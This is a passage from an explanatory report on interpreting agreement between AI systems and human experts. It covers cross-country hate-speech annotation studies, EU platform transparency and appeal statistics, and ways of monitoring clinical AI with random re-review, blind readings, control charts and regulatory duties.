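Local law affects moderation more in some other countries. Facebook and Instagram restricted over 27 million items worldwide under local laws in the second half of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. In a few countries, including Indonesia, Meta blocks content automatically to comply with local law. If the AI's agreement with experts differs between Indonesia and Germany, different rules could be the reason.

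The same words may also mean different things in different countries. The AI may be weaker in one language than another. Reviewers may differ in training or outlook, so that two who understand a post the same way still disagree about whether it breaks the rule.

### Asking several countries about the same posts

Researchers can isolate the effect of the readers by giving people in several countries the same posts, as in the crossed readings described earlier. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* to build CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. Of these, 980 came from an existing, mostly American collection, and 600 from Reddit and YouTube in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people from each of those countries and five from the United States labelled every post as hate or not hate, and each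 country's majority vote became its label for that post.

The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Labels from any two countries matched on 78.8% on average, from 83.7% for Australia and Britain down to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa. Some labels depended on local knowledge. A joke about trees in Harlem, a historically Black part of New York, was labeled hate in every country except South Africa. A post with a slur for Aboriginal Australians was labeled hate in Australia, Britain and South Africa but not in Singapore or the United States.

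Most of the 21% disagreement between countries would have arisen between any two panels of five people. Lee and colleagues also drew random panels of five from all 25 people who had labelled each post, and two such panels agreed only 81% of the time. Country panels agreed about two percentage points less often than random ones, and those from Singapore and South Africa seven points less, gaps too large to be chance.

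The researchers examined 400 of the disputed posts and thought that sarcasm was the most common cause, followed by personal views on divisive topics.

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, each of whom rated 40 English comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each of the 4,554 comments got at least three ratings from each of eight world regions. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

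People within a region disagreed a great deal too. On a scale like kappa's, North Americans scored 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with people elsewhere. The researchers had chosen many comments that earlier annotators disputed, so ordinary posts would produce higher scores. But here too, knowing where someone lives only slightly helps predict how they will label a post. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) takes the same view and uses CREHate to model how a person's background interacts with a particular post.

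Because the posts are identical, neither case mix nor model failure can explain why an AI agrees with one country more than another. Other differences remain:

- Both studies used only English, so they show nothing about how an AI performs in Malay or Arabic.
- People may differ in how readily they admit confusion. In D3CODE, annotators in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I don't understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Chinese-influenced region and sub-Saharan Africa. Some of the others may have guessed, and the analysis dropped the answers of those who said they didn't understand.
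- Lee and colleagues recruited Americans, Singaporeans and everyone else through three different companies, so a gap between Americans and Singaporeans may partly be a gap between two companies' workers.
- Annotators applied a general definition of hate or their own idea of offensiveness. Moderators train on a platform's detailed rules, which may make them agree more.

### Whose judgments language models match

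In CREHate, GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Singapore's annotators also agreed less with one another, which makes their majority label harder to predict, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. On posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, GPT-4 matched 95% of the American labels and 87% of the Singaporean ones. When asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", GPT-4 matched 73.3% of Singapore's labels, slightly fewer than without that wording.

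Later work suggests the same, though much of it tests small or old models. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral judgments with international surveys. The models made cultures look more alike than the surveys did and leaned towards liberal Western views. Multilingual models were not clearly better.

Language can be a separate problem from culture. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three language models judged whether other models had agreed or refused to write misinformation. They matched human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but did worse and less consistently in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Whether a model refused is a fairly factual question, so the weaker results in Igbo probably have more to do with language than with values.

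The choice of model can matter as much as the country. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models on social media comments from Singapore in English, Chinese and Malay. The best model, Phi-4, matched a human check 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91, but agreement between models had a kappa of only about 0.42. Ferrara concludes that the total amount of hate is not well defined when language models do the labelling, and instead reports comparisons between languages, such as which groups are targeted in each. Two countries that measured hate speech with different models could report very different totals for the same posts.

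### What platforms publish in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their moderation decisions to users and to publish regular reports, including the error rates of their automated systems. Platforms with more than 45 million EU users must report accuracy separately for each official EU language. Early reports came in many formats. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports to follow a common template, which appeared in early 2026.

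The template did not make the figures comparable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22, X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which does not separate the languages of a multilingual country like Belgium.

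Platforms had to report three measures. Accuracy is the share of all the software's decisions that were right. Precision is the share of the posts it acted on that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts it caught.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
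| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook appears to be the most accurate, although its software missed almost half of the rule-breaking posts. Its accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if no more than about one post in 100 broke the rules, and software that removed nothing would then be at least 99% accurate. TikTok's figures are consistent only if nearly every post in its test broke the rules. Snapchat's figures cannot all come from the same set of posts, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of almost 90% or more. YouTube's recall would mean that its software caught 15 of every 10,000 rule-breaking posts, yet YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements. A difference that large more likely comes from how YouTube counted than from the software.

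Even the number of decisions is uncertain. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its own rules. Platforms must also send each decision to a public EU database, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 of these actions there.

### One platform, 24 languages

Comparing languages within one platform avoids some of these problems, because the company, the written rules and the definition of an error are the same. For the first half of 2025, Meta published an "automation overturn rate" for Facebook in every official EU language. This is the share of automatically removed content that Facebook had restored by one month after the period ended.

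| Language | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Estonian | 6.4% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Slovak | 9.8% |
| English | 10.7% |
| French | 15.7% |
| German | 18.5% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Maltese | 24.7% |

Facebook restores removed posts at four times the rate in Italian as in Slovenian, but its software may not make four times as many mistakes in Italian. Meta calls the rate only "directionally approximate", because not every restored post was wrongly removed and Facebook does not restore every post it removed by mistake. More mistakes in Italian would also be surprising, since AI usually has far more Italian than Slovenian text to learn from.

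Overturn rates may differ between languages because users break some rules more often in one language than in another. Across the EU, Facebook restored after complaints the equivalent of 7.6% of the posts it removed for nudity, 2.5% of those for hateful conduct and 1.0% of those for spam. These shares are approximate because they include removals by people as well as by software, and some complaints about earlier removals. A language with many removals for nudity and few for spam would have a high overturn rate even if the software worked equally well in every language.

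The overturn rate also ignores posts that the software should have removed but didn't. digiQ, a Slovak online-safety organisation, asked an appeals body to review posts that platforms had left up, mostly hate speech in Slovak. The appeals body found that 84% of those it reviewed broke the platforms' rules on hate speech, and that most of the disputes involved posts that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed. digiQ chose the posts, and they came from several platforms, so the 84% is not an error rate for Slovak. But it is a reason not to be reassured by Facebook's low overturn rate in Slovak, because software that recognises little Slovak hate speech will remove little of it and so have few removals to reverse.

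### Why reversal rates depend on who appeals

A more basic problem is that a platform finds most of its wrong removals only when someone complains. Suppose software makes 1,000 removals in each of two languages, A and B, with 100 of them wrong in each language. Users of both languages appeal 5% of the correct removals. Users of A appeal half of the wrong ones, while users of B appeal a fifth, perhaps because the appeal form is not in their language. Suppose also that reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

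| Per 1,000 removals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong removals appealed | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Correct removals appealed | 45 | 45 | 47.5 |
| Appeals that succeed | 53% | 31% | 34% |
| Removals later reversed | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The software is equally accurate in A and B, but A looks much worse on both measures. In a third language, C, the software makes half as many mistakes and users appeal half of them, but C still looks slightly worse than B.

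If e is the share of removals that are wrong, and users appeal a share a of the wrong removals and b of the correct ones, the share of appeals that succeed is

ea/[ea + (1 − e)b]

The platform knows the result but not e, a or b. In language A, it would see 95 appeals and 50 reversals but learn nothing about the other 905 removals. This is the selective labels problem from the bail cases, except that here the user's decision to appeal determines which outcomes anyone sees.

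In practice, reversal rates vary widely. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, whose decisions are not binding. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* gives a reversal rate of 52% for these bodies, based on more than 1,800 cases.

One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, began with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. It decides whether a platform followed its own rules. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), covering April 2025 to March 2026, shows that it reversed the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which it reviewed the content. In another 7,378 cases, the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content. Counting those as reversals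 would raise the rate to 88%. User Rights, a Berlin body, decided against the platform in 84.4% of all concluded cases and 72.1% of those with a substantive review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights.

A change in who appeals can quickly change the reversal rate. In its first ten months, to August 2025, the centre reversed about 28% of the TikTok decisions it reviewed. In the later report, it reversed 61% of 647 TikTok decisions about individual posts. It reversed 83% of the 291 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, and 43% of the other 356. Much of the rise came from these hate speech cases, though TikTok's moderation may also have got worse. Campaign groups, including digiQ, had sent the centre many such cases about several platforms.

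Differences between countries have the same weakness. The figures below come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), with case numbers calculated from its rounded percentages.

| Country | Most common subject of disputes | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Hate speech (91%) | 9 | 78% |
| Germany | Hate speech (20%) | 83 | 70% |
| Poland | Hate speech (81%) | 90 | 59% |
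| Spain | Nudity and sexual activity (26%) | 74 | 57% |
| France | Hate speech, nudity and sexual activity (18% each) | 108 | 44% |
| Italy | Nudity and sexual activity (23%) | 117 | 39% |

Lithuania had the highest reversal rate in the EU, but it had only nine cases, so the 95% interval runs from 45% to 94%. Campaign groups brought many of the Lithuanian and Polish disputes, whereas individual users brought all of the Spanish disputes and nearly all of the French ones. In Germany, the centre reversed 27 of 30 decisions about restricted goods and dangerous organisations. Without those decisions, Germany's rate would be about 58%, almost the same as Poland's and Spain's.

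Access to the centre also varied. At the time, people could fill in its forms in only six languages, which did not include Polish, Lithuanian or Slovak. In an August 2025 survey, 36% of users said they had heard about the centre from a platform. The centre complained that TikTok mentioned dispute bodies in small grey text at the bottom of a screen.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

The remedy is to take a random sample of removals in each language, whether or not anyone appealed, and have people who know the language and the rule judge them again. In the example, a sample of 500 removals from either A or B would contain about 50 mistakes, for an estimated error rate of 10%, give or take 2.6 points. Detecting a difference between true error rates of 10% and 15% would take about 685 removals per language.

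As in a crossed reading, at least two people should judge each post without knowing its history. They also need to see the original post, with its thread and images, because a translation can lose the sarcasm or slur that made the post hard to judge.

A second sample should come from the posts the software left up. Rule-breaking posts are rare, so a purely random sample is inefficient. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, reviewers would have to read 10,000 to find about ten. They can instead sample more heavily from posts that users reported or the software scored as borderline, include some of the rest, and weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its real size.

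Comparing reviewers across languages is harder than comparing doctors across hospitals, because a Slovene reviewer usually cannot judge a post in Maltese. Bilingual reviewers can make the comparison possible. If people who read both Slovak and Polish find similar error rates in the two languages, while the regular teams find very different ones, the teams are probably applying the rule differently.

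Meta says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its software and reviewers. If it published the results for each language, they would be far more useful than the overturn rate.

### One global standard or many local ones

All of this assumes that reviewers know what a correct decision is. A platform could define correctness by one rule for the whole world or by what people in each country consider acceptable.

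A global standard protects people whose neighbours are prejudiced against them. If most annotators in a country saw nothing wrong with a slur against Roma people, a local standard would make their prejudice the right answer, and an evaluator would count the software's removal of the slur as an error. Posts also cross borders. MDI Global, a Belgian organisation, brought cases about ethnic hatred that had spread among Balkan communities elsewhere in the EU, and it is hard to say whose local standard should apply in those cases.

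Supporters of local standards can reply that a global standard is usually one place's local standard applied everywhere. Private companies write the rules, and most people subject to them have no vote on them. Software can add its own bias, as when GPT-4 matched American labels better than Singaporean ones. If a Singaporean joke offends Americans but no one in Singapore, removing it in Singapore silences someone without protecting anyone. However, the local standard that a platform enforces may be the government's rather than the public's, as with automatic blocking under local law.

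The annotation studies cannot settle this. Davani and colleagues warn that moderation policies should not necessarily differ for a group just because it is more or less likely to call content offensive. They also do not treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's.

Separating the rule from the meaning of the words resolves part of the dispute. Meta can apply its ban on dehumanising comparisons between people and animals everywhere, but Slovak speakers should judge whether a particular Slovak phrase makes such a comparison. A global rule applied by local readers seems the best default for judging an AI, because it holds the AI to the same standard in every language. Where national law also applies, the platform can report a separate agreement rate for it.

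Reviewers could record three answers for each post: what it means, whether it breaks the written rule, and whether they think the rule should forbid it. If Polish and Italian reviewers agree on the first two and differ on the third, neither the AI nor the reviewers are at fault. The platform then has to decide whether to change its rule in one of the countries, and the agreement rate does not determine whether it should.

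## Choosing a response and watching the rate afterwards

Once staff at a site know why its agreement rate is low, they can choose a response. Each cause needs a different response, and responding to the wrong cause can make decisions worse.

| Finding | Evidence needed first | Response | Cost of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites measured agreement differently | Each site's match rule, exclusions, dates and software version | Measure again in the same way | A real problem continues in the meantime |
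| Harder cases | Similar agreement on each type of case, with one person grading difficulty for all sites | Limit the AI to cases it handles well, or train it on more hard ones | Patients lose useful advice |
| Model failure | More AI errors than elsewhere on similar cases, judged by a reference standard | Repair the AI or its data, or suspend it | Patients lose good advice, and the experts' own errors continue |
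| Legitimate local practice | A guideline, approval list or similar record from the time of the decisions | Localise the AI | Undertreatment becomes the AI's standard advice |
| Evaluator bias | A crossed reading that traces the gap to the experts, plus outcomes or an outside panel | Give the experts feedback and training | Experts learn to follow bad advice |
| Deference | Blind readings, a silent period or randomly hidden advice | Have experts decide before they see the advice | Extra work, and experts may resist good advice |

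If the gap is no larger than chance would produce, the site needs more cases before it does anything else.

Mistaking model failure for evaluator bias is especially harmful. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the AI and the experts agreed 80% of the time regardless of which missed more true cases. Training the experts to accept the AI's answer in every disagreement would reduce missed cases from 900 to 300 if the experts had been missing more, but increase them from 300 to 900 if the AI had.

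If the AI may be causing serious harm, it is safer for the site to suspend it first and finish the diagnosis afterwards.

A hospital may need to address deference in only some of its staff. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 trainee radiologists judged invented breast imaging cases. They chose the right management 84.0% of the time when the AI's risk estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it did not. Advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%), which implies that early-stage trainees' accuracy fell from about 77% to 45%. A hospital with similar results could ask only its junior doctors to record a decision before they see the AI's estimate.

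### Three ways to localise an AI

The most transparent method is to write explicit rules, such as "do not recommend this drug while our insurer does not cover it". Anyone can read a rule, check its source and delete it when the insurer changes its policy. At Guy's Cancer Centre, four rules accounted for much of the disagreement with Watson. But rules cover only situations somebody thought of, and they go out of date, so each needs a source and a review date.

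A site can also change the AI's threshold. This suits a site whose experts estimate the same risks as the AI but act at a different level of risk. The change affects how many cases the AI flags, but doesn't make the AI better at distinguishing high-risk cases from low-risk ones.

Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) compared a higher threshold with doctors' own judgments in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* Their health system used an AI to identify hospital patients at high risk of dying, so that doctors would talk with them about the care they wanted. Hospitalists, the doctors who look after inpatients, could agree or disagree with each alert. They disagreed with 15.7% of the 1,830 alerts they answered between December 2020 and December 2024, and did so more often when patients were younger, less severely ill or had certain diagnoses, such as COVID-19.

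The researchers tested two ways of narrowing the high-risk group. One kept only the patients for whom the doctor agreed with the alert, and the other raised the score threshold from 25% to 50%. Both predicted death within 30 days only slightly better than guessing, with AUCs of about 0.55 to 0.57 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For a yes/no answer, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the doctors agreed with alerts only about 10 to 14 percentage points more often for patients who died than for patients who survived.

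Relying on the doctors' answers identified more of the patients who later died, but it also flagged more who survived. That may be worthwhile when the alert leads to a conversation rather than a risky treatment. But the answers added little information about who would die, and they may look more predictive than they were because some patients changed their resuscitation instructions after an alert, which could itself affect when they died.

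The third method is to retrain the AI on local decisions, treating the experts' choices as correct. It needs no list of rules and can pick up differences that nobody has put into words. But it copies local errors along with legitimate practice.

Suppose doctors fail to treat 30% of the patients who need a treatment. If these omissions are random, a model trained on enough decisions will learn that such patients usually get the treatment and may recommend it to all of them, which could make it better than the doctors. But if the doctors routinely leave patients over 75 untreated, the model will learn that pattern. Agreement with the doctors will then rise most for the patients they undertreat.

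If developers had retrained the mortality model on the hospitalists' answers, it would probably have learned to send fewer alerts about younger patients. That would have raised agreement but done little to improve its predictions of death. Retraining is also circular if experts saw the AI's advice before deciding, because the model then learns partly from its own advice. Test results and outcomes are safer training data, as are decisions that experts made without seeing the advice and that an outside panel has checked.

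Explicit rules are the best starting point for most sites, because someone can review them before they affect a patient. A hospital may need the manufacturer's help with any of the three methods. In the United States, a manufacturer can include planned changes to a device in a "predetermined change control plan" and then make them without a new submission to the FDA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

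### Why agreement should not be the target

A manager who has to raise the agreement rate can do so without improving any decisions. The manager can loosen the definition of a match, stop using the AI on difficult cases, or make experts write a long explanation for every override. ICE did something similar when it edited its detention tool to match the decisions officers were already making.

An agreement target can also rule out a better AI. A hospital that required 90% agreement would have rejected the perfect AI in the first section.

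It is reasonable to care about agreement, because advice that experts reject may achieve nothing. In the hospitalist study, doctors who agreed with an alert were much more likely to record a conversation about the patient's wishes or refer the patient to palliative care. That doctors agreed when they were already worried may explain part of this difference. A hospital that wants more of these conversations should count them. The agreement rate is more useful for deciding when to investigate.

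### A control chart for one site

A control chart shows whether a site's rate has changed by more than chance would explain. It uses the same arithmetic as a funnel plot, with months in place of sites. The centre line is the agreement rate p during a baseline period, and the limits for a month with n cases are

p ± 3√[p(1 − p)/n]

With a baseline of 85% and 1,000 cases a month, the limits are 81.6% and 88.4%. If nothing has changed, about one month in 370 will fall outside them. Smaller, lasting changes can stay inside the limits, so analysts often also investigate when eight months in a row fall on the same side of the centre line.

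The site should chart each direction of disagreement separately. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, software and radiologists agreed on 86.8% of 3,113 people. The software alone found an abnormality in 343 people, and the radiologist alone did in 59. If the software-only findings halved and the radiologist-only findings quadrupled, the overall rate would barely move, although the software might be missing far more disease.

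The charts should also mark each software update and start a new baseline after it. Otherwise, the analyst may average the rates of two versions that behave differently.

Finally, experts from the group that makes the routine decisions should judge a small random sample of cases each month without seeing the AI's advice. How often they agree with the AI is an estimate of agreement without the advice, which can be used in the earlier formula for the observed agreement rate to calculate how often experts switch to the AI's answer. If the blind readers came from a different group, the comparison would also include differences between readers.

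In the invented example below, a software update makes the AI recommend action less often. At about the same time, the experts become busier and start switching in half of all disagreements instead of a quarter.

| Per 1,000 cases a month | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine decisions** | | |
| Only the AI says yes | 90 | 60 |
| Only the expert says yes | 60 | 90 |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 85% |
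| **Blind readings, scaled up to all cases** | | |
| Only the AI says yes | 120 | 120 |
| Only the expert says yes | 80 | 180 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 70% |

The overall rate stays at 85% because the experts' greater deference offsets a ten-point fall in agreement without the advice. The number of cases a month in which the AI persuades experts not to act rises from 20 (80 − 60) before the update to 90 (180 − 90) after it.

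The charts for each direction would raise an alarm in the first month. Disagreements where only the AI says yes fall to 60, below the lower limit of about 63, and those where only the expert says yes rise to 90, above the upper limit of about 83. However, these charts alone could mislead the analyst into thinking that the AI is raising fewer false alarms, when the blind readings show that experts working alone would still disagree with 120 of its yes answers.

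Blind readings take longer to show a change. If the 80% baseline is well established, about 140 readings give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. At 50 readings a month, that takes nearly three months, so it makes sense to do more blind readings just after an update.

A quicker check is to run the old and new versions on the same past cases. Here, they would give different answers in at least 100 of every 1,000 cases. The analyst could then compare those answers with test results or outcomes to see whether the new version is worse or the experts had been acting too readily.

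Some useful warning signs do not depend on the experts. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) proposes tracking whether the AI's inputs and outputs stay stable and how far its predictions move from those at launch. An alert leads to a search for the cause, which may be a fault in the data feed rather than in the AI. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a tool that flags brain scans on which an AI's answer is uncertain. These flags could help a site choose cases for review.

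### The Assess-AI registry

Radiology departments in the United States can already get some of this information. In November 2024, the American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI, a registry that collects AI results and radiologists' reports from participating facilities. It covers uses such as detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and spinal fractures, according to The ICE Community. The college's *Assess-AI FAQs* says the registry also records the software version and scanning equipment, and compares each facility with similar ones.

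The *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes a monthly dashboard that shows a facility's agreement rate beside the national rate. If disagreements increase, staff can trace the individual cases and look for the cause. This is a good basis for monitoring, but the figures need careful interpretation for three reasons.

The dashboard's 95% confidence interval around the national rate does not account for the facility's size. If the national rate were 90% across 100,000 cases, the interval would extend only 0.2 percentage points either side. A facility with 200 cases and the same long-run rate would fall outside it about nine times in ten. Funnel limits based on the facility's number of cases would avoid these false alarms.

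The registry also uses a language model to extract findings from the reports. If the model misread 2% of them, true agreement of 95% would appear as about 93%. The college notes that reports vary greatly between institutions, so the error could be larger at some than at others. It calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models make mistakes.

The most serious limitation is that radiologists may have seen the AI's result before writing the report. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, for example, 18 radiologists wrote all 650 reports with full access to the AI's output. High agreement with such reports could mean that the AI is good or that the radiologists deferred to it. To find out which, facilities would need to add their own readings by radiologists who haven't seen the AI's output.

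### Duties to monitor in the United States

US manufacturers have general duties to deal with feedback, complaints and faulty products. Industry groups argue that these duties are enough for AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The FDA's advice on AI is still a draft. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft, from January 2025, as saying that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing the draft a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

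Some advisory AI may fall outside these duties. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* notes that the FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis clinicians can review themselves. That makes local monitoring more important, especially since clinicians may not have time to review the analysis.

Hospitals may get more practical help with monitoring AI devices. In December 2026, the FDA contracted ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, to monitor AI devices in real use. ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate devices after installation, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI advises buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. In 2026, the American College of Radiology also approved a standard under which practices should keep an inventory of their AI tools,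 watch for changes in performance and define "stop rules".

### Duties to monitor in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in medicine and law enforcement. *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. *Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) requires organisations that use a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If these organisations have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

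These duties are not yet in effect for high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to the following dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, for stand-alone systems, such as those used in law enforcement.
- **August 2, 2028**, for AI in regulated products, a group that includes medical devices, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.
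- **August 2, 2030**, for older systems intended for public authorities.

Other systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. But medical device manufacturers already have to monitor their products under separate EU law, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

The user's duty depends heavily on the provider's instructions, and neither article requires measuring agreement rates or doing blind readings. A hospital that wants disagreements broken down by direction and software version should put that in its purchase contract. It should also keep its records for longer than the six-month minimum the law sets for automatic logs, or it may have no baseline when it needs to compare two versions.
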